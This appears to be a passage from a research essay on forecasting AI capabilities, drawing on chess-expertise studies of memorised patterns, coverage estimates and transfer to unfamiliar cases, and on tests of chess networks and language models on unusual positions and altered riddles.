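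The MAPP program recalled about as many pieces as a class A player. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated well beyond that level to estimate that recalling as many as a master would take 10,000 to 100,000 chunks. According to *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998), later writers often shortened this range to 50,000. Kahneman and Klein give it as 50,000 to 100,000, which omits the lower half. A reader who sees only the figure of 50,000 could easily mistake it for a count, when it is the middle of a wide estimated range.

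Dennis Holding, the critic of the chunk theory, thought that 2,500 chunks might be enough. He assumed that a chunk records how pieces relate to one another but not which squares they stand on, so one chunk could cover the same group anywhere on the board. The evidence is against this assumption, because players remember a position less well when it is mirrored and familiar groups land on unfamiliar squares. He also suggested halving the figure by counting matching White and Black patterns as one, but MAPP already did that.

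In a later program, described in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon simulated the recall of class A players, experts and masters with 500, 10,000 and 300,000 chunks. They chose these sizes to fit the human results, and the largest version still remembered somewhat less than real masters did. They acknowledge that they have no strong independent evidence of how many chunks a master has. Estimates for a master thus run from Holding's 2,500 to 300,000. Even without Holding's figure, the highest is thirty times the lowest, so a forecaster who uses a number from chess should treat it as a rough order of magnitude.

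### Counting memorised openings

Masters also memorise sequences of opening moves, and game records contain evidence of this. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, compared 76,562 games from 2008 with a commercial database of known openings. They noted when a player first made a move that was not in the database, and assumed that this player had known the moves up to that point. On this measure, masters knew openings to a depth of 18 half-moves and class B players to 14.

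Depth is measured, but the number of moves a player has memorised is estimated from an assumption about how many replies he prepares for. Suppose a master always plays the same move in a given position and prepares for three replies each time. In 18 half-moves the opponent replies nine times, which gives 3⁹, or 19,683, lines. Adding up the moves at every step, for games with White and with Black, gives 98,410. The estimate that masters memorise about 100,000 opening moves comes from this calculation.

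| Assumption about a master's preparation | Moves memorised |
|---|---|
| One move of his own, two replies by the opponent | 3,577 |
| One move of his own, three replies by the opponent | 98,410 |
| Two moves for each side | 1,055,865 |

Earlier work had suggested two replies. Chassy and Gobet preferred three because computers have shown that some moves once thought unplayable are fine. That change multiplies the estimate by more than 27. As a check, they cite two strong players who could distinguish positions in their own games from other positions with about 90 to 97 percent accuracy, which suggests that each remembered some 30,000 half-moves. Three times that number seems possible, though recognising a position is easier than recalling the right move. Some players may also have found known moves through general principles rather than memory, and others may have left a known line on purpose.

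Memorised openings apply less widely than chunks. Chassy and Gobet describe an opening move as single-use knowledge because it is good for exactly one position. Known theory covered about the first 17 of the 79 half-moves in an average game. After that, memorised moves no longer helped the players, though chunks still could. A store of 100,000 single-use answers can therefore cover much less than a smaller store of patterns that recur in many positions. A forecaster who hears that a model has seen millions of examples should ask whether it has learned single-use answers or recurring patterns from them.

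### Why each gain takes more patterns than the last

The most useful result for a forecaster may be the way performance grows as the store gets larger. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, let a simple chess-memory program learn from several thousand positions in grandmasters' games. In each position it looked at twenty random squares and stored any new pattern it found nearby. They stopped the learning at 14 points, up to a store of 70,000 chunks, and tested the program each time on 50 positions it had not seen before. The share of pieces it recalled followed a simple formula:

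recall = a + b × log(number of chunks)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results. The formula accounted for more than 98 percent of the variation in recall. With logarithms to base 10, multiplying the number of chunks by ten adds 1 to the logarithm and so always adds b percentage points to recall. If a program recalls 40 percent of the pieces with 1,000 chunks and 55 percent with 10,000, it should recall 70 percent with 100,000. The second gain of 15 points would take 90,000 new chunks, ten times as many as the first.

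A likely explanation is that some patterns are much more common than others, and a learner meets the common ones first. In many collections, the second most common item turns up about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. If chess patterns behave like this, the ten most common patterns together occur about 2.9 times as often as the most common one alone, the top hundred about 5.2 times, and the top thousand about 7.5 times. Each tenfold increase in the number of patterns adds about 2.3 to this ratio, which gives the same logarithmic curve.

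The curve also shows why estimates of how many chunks a master has stored vary so much. Recall rises by 15 points for every tenfold increase in chunks, so a five-point error in a master's recall changes the estimate by a factor of more than two. Simon and Gilmartin's range of 10,000 to 100,000 chunks corresponds to a difference of only 15 points in recall.

Recall can't exceed 100 percent, so the formula's curve must eventually flatten. The close fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because averages from a program vary much less than results from people. Remembering pieces is only part of playing well. For neural networks, direct measurements of how they improve with size and data are a better guide.

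The number of opening moves to memorise grows in a similar way. Players in each higher class know only about 1.25 more half-moves of theory. But assuming three replies, a player has to learn about 26,000 new moves to go from class A to candidate master, and about 39,000 to go from candidate master to master.

### Estimating coverage from a sample

Nobody can count the chunks in a neural network, and such counts are uncertain even for chess, a well-studied skill. But a forecaster can estimate coverage from a sample of cases sorted into types, without knowing how many chunks are stored.

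The obvious method, using observed frequencies as probabilities, leaves no chance for anything not yet observed. Sampson, in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation*, gives the example of someone who logs the first thousand birds in a garden, 58 of which are blackbirds. This method puts the chance that the next bird is a blackbird at 58 in 1,000. The chances for all the species on the list then add up to 100 percent, which leaves a chance of zero for a nightingale that visits occasionally but hasn't come yet.

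Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published a better method, and gave Alan Turing the credit for its central formula. The chance that the next case belongs to a type not yet seen is approximately

n₁ / N

where N is the number of cases in the sample and n₁ is the number of types that occur in it exactly once.

If we shuffle the sample, the last case is of a type not seen earlier only if that type occurs once in the whole sample. This is true of n₁ of the N cases, so the chance that the last case is new is n₁/N. The next case to arrive is in almost the same position, so its chance of being new is about n₁/N too.

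Suppose an engineer has sorted 10,000 equipment faults into types, and 900 of the types occurred only once. The chance that the next fault is of an unseen type is about 900/10,000, or 9 percent, so coverage is about 91 percent. With this many cases the estimate is quite precise. The standard error of n₁, the number of types that occurred once, is at most about its square root. Here that is 30 out of 10,000, or 0.3 percentage points.

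Good worked through four real samples.

| Sample | Cases | Types | Types seen once | Chance that the next case is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths in a light trap | 15,609 | 240 | 35 | 0.2% |
| Words in American newspapers | 43,989 | 6,001 | 2,976 | 7% |
| Nouns in an essay by Macaulay | 8,045 | 2,048 | 990 | 12% |
| Chess openings in a magazine | 385 | 174 | 126 | 33% |

The moth collector has seen nearly everything that flies into the trap, but a chess player who learned all 174 openings in the magazine would still fail to recognise a third of future ones. In both samples of text, about half of the different words occurred only once, as one would expect if word frequencies fall off as described above for chess patterns.

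Most of the coverage in the chess sample comes from the common openings. The 26 openings that occurred at least three times would cover about 49 percent of future games. Adding the 22 that occurred twice raises this to 55 percent, and then adding the 126 that occurred once raises it to 67 percent.

These figures assume that one example of a type is enough to learn it. If a model needs two, types with only one example don't count as covered, and the uncovered share becomes (n₁ + 2n₂)/N, where n₂ is the number of types that occur exactly twice. If 300 of the engineer's fault types occurred twice, the uncovered share would rise from 9 to 15 percent. If a model needs k examples of a type, the uncovered share is about the proportion of the sample that belongs to types with k cases or fewer.

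The same method roughly estimates how many more examples a model needs. The engineer can estimate the unseen share from a random 1,000 of the faults and again from all 10,000. If it fell from 14 to 9 percent, another tenfold increase might bring it to about 4 percent. Extending the trend much further would be unwise, because it would soon predict a share below zero. Good made a similar extrapolation for chess and estimated 1,132 openings in total, but warned that his sample was too small to rely on the result.

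### When the estimate fails

The result depends on what counts as the same type. Good treated two openings as the same if their first six half-moves matched. If he had compared complete games, nearly all of the 385 would have been unique, and the estimated chance of a new one would have been near 100 percent. If he had compared only the first move, the estimate would have been close to zero. The right definition depends on the learner. Two cases belong to the same type if a model that has learned one can handle the other, and a forecaster has to test whether it can.

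Repeated cases make the estimate too low. If one broken pump produces fifty reports, its fault no longer looks rare, even though it happened only once. If every report appears twice in the file, no type occurs exactly once and the formula gives zero. Forecasters should therefore remove duplicates and count each incident once.

The formula also assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the sample. But fields change. Chess players in 2000, for example, used different openings from those of 1900. A forecaster can check for this by making the estimate from older cases and then counting how many newer cases are of unseen types. Gaps in coverage matter more in fields where the rare types are the dangerous ones, because 91 percent coverage may then leave out most of the harm.

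The estimate fails most badly when an adversary picks the cases. The engineer's 9 percent applies to accidental faults, but a saboteur who knows which faults the system recognises can always choose one it doesn't. Chess players do this to each other by preparing new moves at home to take opponents out of the positions they have studied. Some players learn a second set of openings to be harder to prepare for, which roughly doubles what they have to memorise. The share of past attacks that were new is therefore a poor guide to the next one. A defender would do better to estimate how much time and skill an attacker needs to find something new.

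An attacker's freedom to choose has the opposite effect when the model is attacking, and an average score over all targets can then understate the danger. A model that recognises only 10 percent of computer systems well enough to break into them would do badly against a random target. But if its users can find out which systems those are, they can attack only those.

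## Measuring how far human expertise carries into unfamiliar cases

A forecaster who has estimated a model's coverage also needs to know how well the model will do on cases outside that coverage. It may do quite well, because a case that is new as a whole can still have a lot in common with familiar ones. Human experts provide a baseline. Psychologists have tested them on cases at various distances from what they know and measured how much of their skill remained. Most of these experts were chess players, whose ratings let researchers express a loss of skill as a difference in playing strength.

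### Outside the speciality

Chess players specialise in certain openings, and the opening affects what the board looks like for many moves afterwards, so a player knows some kinds of position much better than others. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, used this to separate familiarity from general skill. Their players ranged from candidate masters (the class just below master) to grandmasters, and specialised in one of two openings. The players recalled positions and looked for good moves in positions from their own opening, positions from the other opening, and neutral positions that were hard to assign to any opening. Positions unfamiliar to one group were familiar to the other, so the researchers could distinguish unfamiliar positions from hard ones.

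*No level up!* (Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) reports that all but one of the players did best on positions from their own opening. On other positions, they performed about one standard deviation lower, which is 200 rating points in chess. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent. Chassy and Gobet describe the effect as a grandmaster playing at the level of a master. The drop is slightly smaller than the 240 points Regan found for a sixfold cut in thinking time.

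A chess player's rating comes largely from games in openings he has chosen to study, so it already includes much of the benefit of specialising. Similarly, a test of mostly common cases will overstate how well a model does on rarer ones.

Outside their own openings, the players also considered more moves and looked less far ahead. Gobet's thinking-aloud study showed that weaker players search this way even in ordinary positions. A wider, shallower search may therefore mean that an expert is short of useful patterns, and an observer can notice it before knowing whether the answer is right.

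Studies of medicine, political science and the design of experiments found a similar loss. Gobet and colleagues report that experts in these fields fell back on general problem-solving methods when they had no specialised knowledge to apply, and lost some of their advantage.

### Mirrored boards

Gobet and Simon made chess positions less familiar without making them harder to play. They gave 25 players the five-second recall test with positions from obscure master games. The researchers left some positions unchanged. In others they swapped White's and Black's arrangements, so that a White king on g1 became a Black king on g8. In a third group they swapped left and right, which moved the same king to b1, and in a fourth they made both changes.

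If neither player can still castle, swapping left and right in a chess position leaves the same moves good, only on the other side of the board. But the swap makes the position unusual. In a database of 10,500 games, 82 percent of White's kings stood on the three right-hand columns after 20 moves, and only 10 percent on the three left-hand ones.

Exchanging the colours made no reliable difference to recall, so the table combines boards with and without that change.

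| | Masters | Experts | Class A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of players | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Pieces recalled, left and right unchanged | 77.3% | 49.7% | 34.5% |
| Pieces recalled, left and right swapped | 62.9% | 38.6% | 27.5% |
| Share of recall lost | 19% | 22% | 20% |

Masters lost the most percentage points, but every class lost about a fifth of what it could normally recall. The players' ratings allow a rough conversion into playing strength. The masters were rated 249 points above the experts on average and recalled 27.6 percentage points more. Their loss of 14.4 percentage points is about half of that difference in recall, which corresponds to about 130 rating points. The same calculation for the experts gives about 190. With so few players these figures are very approximate, but they suggest that swapping left and right reduces playing strength a little less than leaving one's opening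 does.

Gobet and Simon ran the same test on a simple chess-memory program that stored every pattern together with its squares. The program lost 11.4 percentage points on average, and the players lost 10.3. This is good evidence that much of what players store is tied to particular squares. But the experiment can't rule out that players also store some patterns in a more general form, and Gobet and Simon think they probably do.

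### Familiar parts in new combinations

Pertti Saariluoma changed the board more drastically by cutting positions into quarters and swapping two quarters diagonally. Players remembered the unmoved quarters fairly well, but remembered the moved ones even less well than randomly placed pieces. When he moved all four quarters, recall of the whole board fell almost to the level for random positions.

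The players may have ignored the quarters that looked odd, so Saariluoma also built boards from quarters of four different games, leaving each quarter in its original place. Some of these positions could never arise in a legal game, but players remembered them about as well as real ones.

The players could still recognise the small patterns within each quarter. But remembering a hybrid board may be much easier than playing it, because a good move depends on how pieces in different quarters affect one another, and Saariluoma had made those interactions unfamiliar.

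Chess players also know some concepts that are more abstract than any arrangement of pieces. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* gives the example of a "bad bishop", which is stuck behind pawns on squares of its own colour. Two boards can both contain one and otherwise look nothing alike. Lane and Chang argue that concepts like this also help players remember positions. Gobet and Simon agree that masters have such concepts but think the concepts take longer to apply than specific patterns. If so, a five-second test will understate how much general knowledge could help a player who has ten minutes to think.

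### When a familiar answer gets in the way

Experts can lose far more skill in a position that contains something very familiar. This is the Einstellung effect, named after a German word for a mental set, in which a solution that comes to mind at once keeps people from finding a better one. Saariluoma showed that chess players often choose a familiar solution over a shorter one, but he didn't check whether they could find the shorter one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) added that check in *Inflexibility of experts*.

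In their first experiment, 34 strong players had unlimited time to find the shortest win in a position. All of them first saw a "smothered mate", a well-known five-move sequence that traps the king behind its own pieces. The position also contained a less familiar checkmate in three moves. All six grandmasters found it, but only three of the six international masters, two of the eleven masters and none of the eleven candidate masters did. When the researchers moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, everyone who had missed the three-move mate found it.

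The researchers measured the size of the effect by giving weaker players only the version without the familiar solution. They repeated the comparison in a second experiment with four ordinary problems, in which players had to find the best move. Each row of the table compares two groups of players about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, apart, with the stronger group on the left.

| Familiar solution available | Found the best one | Familiar solution removed | Found the best one |
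|---|---|---|---|
| International masters, first experiment | 50% | Class A | 63% |
| Masters, first experiment | 18% | Class B | 13% |
| Candidate masters, first experiment | 0% | Class C | 0% |
| International masters and grandmasters, second experiment | 92% | Class A | 91% |
| Masters, second experiment | 69% | Class B | 66% |
| Candidate masters, second experiment | 35% | Class C | 47% |

The two zeros are weak evidence of the effect's size, because players of very different strength can all fail a hard problem. The other rows support an estimate of about three standard deviations, three times the loss that specialists suffered outside their openings.

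Much of this loss may come from stopping too soon. Players who missed the three-move mate had looked for something better for only eight or nine seconds. When the smothered mate was removed from the position, the average time to find the three-move mate was 23 seconds for international masters, 44 seconds for masters and two minutes for candidate masters. Bilalić and colleagues argue that lack of effort doesn't explain the failures, because the players who succeeded had looked for no longer than those who failed. But stronger players need less time, so nine seconds may have been enough for a grandmaster and far too little for a candidate master. The experiment would have been more informative if some players had been told nothing and others had been made to keep looking for several minutes.

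The strongest players' performance fell least. In the second experiment, international masters and grandmasters saw the best move immediately about half the time, while candidate masters did so only 9 percent of the time. When the strongest players didn't see it immediately, they nearly always found it later. Bilalić and colleagues attribute this to greater knowledge, since a player with more experience can recall even a rare solution quickly. On this view, players usually overcome a misleading pattern by learning more patterns.

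Their third experiment tested twelve chess players who specialized in a single line of play. In the first position, a standard plan worked. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed. All twelve solved both. In the third, the bishop stayed on that square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters solved this position, and none of the other seven players did. Most players mentioned the plan but rejected it. They probably treated the bishop's position as a sign that the plan fails, without checking whether the reason for the failure still applied.

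These positions were barely unfamiliar, so a forecaster who ranked test cases only by how unusual they look would expect experts' performance to drop least on them. In fact, the drop was very large. Cases with a tempting wrong answer therefore need a separate test.

Something similar may happen outside games. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study in which expert bushfire fighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on the context in which researchers presented the problem. Only one senior expert resolved the contradiction.

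### Changed rules and other fields

Changing a game's rules takes experts further from what they know. The psychologists Frensch and Sternberg had people play altered versions of bridge against a computer. Experts still beat novices, but changes to the game's deep structure gave experts more trouble than novices, while novices suffered more from changes in appearance. Bilalić and colleagues object that bridge with new rules is a new game, in which nobody is yet an expert. Similarly, a forecaster will often have to decide whether a task is an unfamiliar case of a known skill or a different skill.

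Researchers have asked whether far transfer occurs, meaning that a skill carries over to a field only loosely related to the one in which it was learned. More than a century ago, Thorndike and Woodworth proposed that a skill carries over only to the extent that the two fields share components. For example, a pianist's knowledge of music theory helps her understand a violin concerto, but she can't play the violin part without a great deal of practice.

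Evidence from chess fits this theory well. Gobet and colleagues report that chess players' visual skills don't extend to remembering shapes, and that their planning skills don't carry over to the Tower of London, a puzzle psychologists use to test planning.

*Your move* cites a review by Sala and Gobet of 24 studies, which compared 2,788 young people who learned chess with 2,433 who didn't. The chess groups improved by about a third of a standard deviation more on tests of thinking and school subjects. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) distrust this result because most of the studies compared chess lessons with no special activity. The children may have improved because the lessons were new and exciting or because they expected to improve. The one chess study that gave the other children a different activity found a gain of only 0.10 standard deviations.

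The same comparison is possible for music lessons and for exercises that train working memory, and there it rests on many more results.

| Gain in other skills, in standard deviations | Compared with no special activity | Compared with another activity |
|---|---|---|
| Music lessons | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working-memory training | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Working-memory training improved children's performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, even when compared with another activity. But the benefits were limited to tasks similar to those the children had practised.

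Newer reviews support this. Sala and Gobet (2020), in *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, conclude that skills carry over at best to similar fields. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a 2024 review, reached the same conclusion about general mental training for athletes. The evidence on whether action video games are an exception is mixed. Several studies found that players had better attention, but when Gobet and colleagues tested 92 students, more expert players did no better on two attention tasks. Their result is fairly weak evidence, because the study counted students as experts if they said they completed more than three quarters of the games they played.

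Most of this research followed children through a course of lessons, so it can't rule out that decades of practice have wider effects. It is also compatible with chess players scoring about half a standard deviation above non-players on tests of general mental ability, which Sala and Gobet explain by abler people being more likely to take up chess and do well at it. A forecaster can similarly mistake a correlation between an AI model's skills for evidence that training one improves the other. If models that score well on chess puzzles also score well on mathematics, both skills may come from larger models and more training, and extra training on chess might do nothing for mathematics.

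### Routine and adaptive expertise

Two people who do equally well on familiar work can differ greatly when the work changes. The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine from adaptive expertise. According to the research website Global Cognition, routine experts reliably solve problems with procedures they have used many times, while adaptive experts can also invent new procedures. A routine cook may make an excellent sauce from a recipe but be stuck if the eggs run out, while an adaptive cook knows what the eggs do and can work out what might replace them.

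This distinction differs from the one between stored patterns and procedures. Someone who can do long multiplication without understanding why it works is still a routine expert, because the procedure doesn't help them find a square root. A forecaster therefore also has to ask, when a skill depends on a procedure, whether the model could change that procedure or build another one.

Ordinary results don't show which kind of expert someone is, and success on an unfamiliar case is ambiguous too. The grandmasters who overcame the Einstellung effect may have been better at inventing solutions or may have known more of them. In their third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues tested only specialists in the same line of play to reduce the difference in knowledge. They still thought the grandmasters' better judgment of the position came partly from knowledge.

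### What carries over to models

A forecaster can order tests of an AI model in the same way. If the engineer from the coverage example has a model that diagnoses faults in pumps, the tests might look like this.

| Change | Version for chess players | Version for the pump model |
|---|---|---|
| Another speciality | Positions from an opening they don't play | A make of pump that is rare in the training data |
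| Same problem, different appearance | Left and right swapped | The same readings from sensors in a different order |
| Familiar parts, new combination | Quarters of four different games | Two known faults at the same time |
| A tempting wrong answer | A familiar checkmate that is not the shortest | Readings that usually mean a worn bearing, with one detail that rules it out |
| Another field | Puzzles or school mathematics | Faults in an electrical grid |

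The better experiments also change how familiar a case is while keeping its difficulty the same, or they measure the difficulty separately. They compare the loss in performance on unfamiliar cases with the performance of weaker players, which is easier to interpret than a fall in percentage points. The engineer could likewise report that the model does as well on rare pumps as last year's model did on common ones.

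The sizes of the human losses don't carry over to models. A grandmaster has time to master only a few openings, while a model may have trained on all of them, so it might lose nothing where the grandmaster loses 200 points. Developers can also easily add mirrored boards to the training data. But a model may do badly after a change that people barely notice. Distance therefore has to be measured from what the model saw in training, and the order of difficulty for people is only a first guess at the order for a model. The near absence of far transfer in children is an especially poor guide to a model that learned from text about thousands of fields at once.

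The engineer can't get these sizes by asking experts either. Bilalić and colleagues showed twelve strong players both solutions to the smothered-mate problem and asked how many others would find the shorter one. They guessed 74 percent of masters and 59 percent of candidate masters, and one said that no master would miss it. In fact, only two of the eleven masters (18 percent) and none of the candidate masters found it.

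## Testing a model on unfamiliar cases

An engineer could quickly write unfamiliar faults for the pump model, but a low score on them would be hard to interpret. The model might rely on stored patterns that don't match these faults, or the faults might be harder for anyone. Researchers have mostly tested models on unfamiliar cases in chess and word puzzles, where these explanations are easier to tell apart.

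### Building the test

An out-of-distribution test uses kinds of cases that were absent or very rare in a model's training data. Four steps make its result easier to interpret.

1. **Keep the rules and change the surface.** A chess position with three white queens looks odd, but the pieces move as usual, so a player who knows the rules has everything needed to solve it. If the rules change too, the test measures how well the model learns a new task.
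2. **Grade the cases by their distance from the training data.** With only one unfamiliar set, a forecaster can't tell whether performance falls gradually or collapses. Researchers who train their own model can remove one kind of case from the data beforehand. For a commercial model they need a stand-in, such as how often a case appears in public records.
3. **Score legal answers separately from good ones.** If the pump model blames a valve that this pump doesn't have, it has broken a rule. If it blames the wrong bearing, it has only made a bad diagnosis.
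4. **Give the same cases to a solver that doesn't depend on familiarity, and to one that guesses.** If a solver that works everything out also does worse, the cases are harder as well as stranger. The guesser's score shows how much a model could get by luck.

### Chess networks that do not search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a neural network with 270 million parameters (adjustable weights) to play chess without look-ahead search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a strong chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. The network learned to predict those estimates. In a game, it plays the move with the highest prediction, so Stockfish did all the searching beforehand, when it made the estimates.

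The network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles and reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the gap. People often resign lost positions, while programs play on, so the network can still fail to win. Because people and programs seldom play each other, their Lichess ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively than people do.

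About 14.7 percent of the ordinary test positions were also in the training set, mostly from the first few moves of a game. Only 1.3 percent of the puzzle positions were, so the network can't have solved the puzzles by remembering whole boards. But nearly all the boards came from ordinary games between people, and small patterns recur in such games. The study therefore shows that the network can handle new boards, but provides little evidence about how it would handle new kinds of board.

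In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size on the same data, but first removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions. The removed positions, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one colour on squares of the same colour, can arise only after a pawn has reached the far side and become another piece. The researchers then tested the network on such boards and on stranger ones.

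| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-square-colour bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-square-colour bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
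| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
| Boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network made only four illegal moves on puzzles with boards unlike any it had seen. In all four, it tried to move a pinned piece, which can't move because that would expose its own king. It handled pinned pieces correctly in the other 338 puzzles that had one.

The quality of the network's moves is harder to judge. It found the whole winning sequence in 58.8 percent of ordinary puzzles and 54.7 percent of unfamiliar ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, the difference could be due to chance. But puzzles usually have one clearly best move, while many other positions have several good ones, so a move there that differs from Stockfish's may still be fine.

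Counting any of Stockfish's ten best moves as correct is too lenient. By that measure, the network scored 88.8 percent on Chess960 starting positions, in which the pieces behind the pawns are shuffled. But these positions have at most 20 legal moves, and only about a dozen are common choices. A player who guessed among that dozen could score about 83 percent.

In 72 percent of the 959 Chess960 positions, the network moved one of the same two pawns two squares forward. Stockfish chose those two moves in only 28 percent. The network was apparently playing its usual openings regardless of where the other pieces stood.

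### Why the choice of opponent changes the result

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of the six players in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, and its share of the points fell from 61 to 36 percent. That drop is equivalent to roughly 200 rating points, about what human specialists lost outside their own openings. On Lichess, however, the network did as well in Chess960 (rated 1571) as in standard chess (1550).

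Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because people also rely on memorised openings. Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way wherever the pieces start, so it loses little skill in Chess960, and games against it show the full drop in the network's play. If human opponents lose as much skill as the network does, its rating against them stays the same even though it plays worse.

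The Lichess ratings are weak evidence for this, because the opponents differed. In standard chess, 14 percent of the network's opponents were people, and the average opponent was rated 1572. In Chess960, 57 percent were people, and the average rating was 2041. The figures are also hard to reconcile, since a player rated 1571 should score about 6 percent against opponents rated 2041, but the network scored 30 percent. Perhaps it played a mixture of weak and very strong players, or its rating had not yet settled.

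To find out how much skill a model has lost, a forecaster should compare it with something that unfamiliarity doesn't affect. If the question is whether the model would beat people in an unfamiliar situation, the forecaster should compare it with people in that situation, because a model can lose a great deal of skill and still win if its opponents lose more.

The network did worst in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. About 96 percent of the network's moves were legal, but it came last, winning 107 of 500 games. However, Horde is largely a new task because it changes the aim of the game.

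### Language models on strange positions

A network trained only on chess may be a poor guide to general language models, which learn chess from whatever text about it they happen to read. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested several of these models on 500 positions at each of three distances:

- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
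- Moderately unfamiliar positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and none were in the database.
- The strangest positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The researchers measured how much worse the position became after that move, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave an illegal move the full 1,000.

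For three generations of OpenAI's GPT models, the average loss was 4.75 times higher on moderately unfamiliar positions than on familiar ones, and 7.79 times higher on the strangest. The published percentages imply that 7.79 is the average of about 1.7 for GPT-3.5, 5.3 for GPT-4o and 16 for GPT-5. GPT-5 had the largest gap even though it played best at every level of unfamiliarity, because it had improved enormously on familiar positions and only a little on the strangest. GPT-3.5 had the smallest gap because it played badly on all of them.

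All these figures come from models that did little or no reasoning before answering. Pleiss and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with moderate reasoning effort, which lowered its average loss by 72 percent.

| GPT-5 | Familiar | Moderately unfamiliar | Strangest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| Average loss, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Reduction | 77% | 85% | 65% |
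| Tokens (pieces of text) per position, moderate reasoning | 3,400 | 11,800 | 17,000 |

Reasoning helped on all types of positions, but it widened the gap between familiar positions and the strangest ones from about 16-fold to 25-fold. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised.

The figures do not fully support that conclusion. Because the researchers capped the loss at 1,000, the gap with minimal reasoning could not have exceeded about 19 times, even if GPT-5 had made an illegal move in all of the strangest positions. The gap could reach 25 times only because reasoning had improved GPT-5's play on familiar positions. On moderately unfamiliar positions, reasoning narrowed the gap from about 9.6 times to 6.2 times, and that degree of unfamiliarity is probably closer to what a model will encounter in use.

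Even with reasoning, GPT-5 played very poorly in the strangest positions, losing the equivalent of a knight or bishop per move. But its share of legal moves in those positions rose from 35 to 88 percent with reasoning, when each move was read from its start and end squares. A forecaster should report the loss at each distance from familiar positions as well as the ratio between the losses, because the ratio can get worse even when the model improves at every distance.

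### High scores from a narrow model

Models can also do well on a test because it resembles their training. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a language model with 25 million parameters only on chess positions and their best moves. A version trained on 13.3 million puzzles found the best move in 81.7 percent of the positions in new checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of chess games and writing, found it in 27.9 percent.

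Tang concludes that such models score well largely through pattern-matching. The result shows that a model can score well on puzzles without any wider ability, but it can't show how ChessGPT got its score.

Tang also trained the same design on positions from games that Stockfish had played against itself. This version found the best move in 2.2 percent of the puzzle positions, and only 28 percent of its moves were legal. It may have failed because games are poor preparation for puzzles, or because it had just 54,681 positions to learn from, about 240 times fewer than the puzzle version. Training a third version on 54,681 puzzles would separate the two explanations.

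In another experiment, Tang gave a general language model up to ten attempts at each position, with a program that rejected bad moves and listed the legal ones. The share of positions in which the model produced a legal move rose from 19 to 95 percent, and the share in which it found the best move rose from 1.2 to 21.2 percent. Much of this gain may have come from the checker, since someone who guessed ten different moves out of 40 legal ones would find the best a quarter of the time. Anyone who has such a checker would still benefit, so a forecaster should ask whether users can easily find out which of a model's answers work.

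### Riddles without the trick

For human experts, some of the largest losses came from positions with a tempting wrong answer. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for language models in *The Riddle Riddle*. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the right answer is simply that Monday comes after Sunday.

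The researchers gave 30 such pairs to nine models and 100 people.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Most of the models' mistakes on altered riddles came from treating a straightforward question as a trick question. The researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that stored answers interfered with solving the altered riddles.

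People and models were not tested under quite the same conditions. Each person answered three real and three altered riddles, so they could notice that some had no trick, while the models saw each riddle on its own. The researchers also left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, but they couldn't do the same for models. Questions such as "How is this possible?" also suggest a trick, though people saw the same wording and were usually not misled by it.

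Results varied widely between models. By the study's estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 30 percent of the altered riddles and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 91 percent. Each could recite 43 percent of the real riddles almost word for word, so remembering a riddle doesn't force a model to give the remembered answer. For a forecast of what AI can do, the 91 percent matters more than the average of 50.7 percent.

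### Following rules without examples

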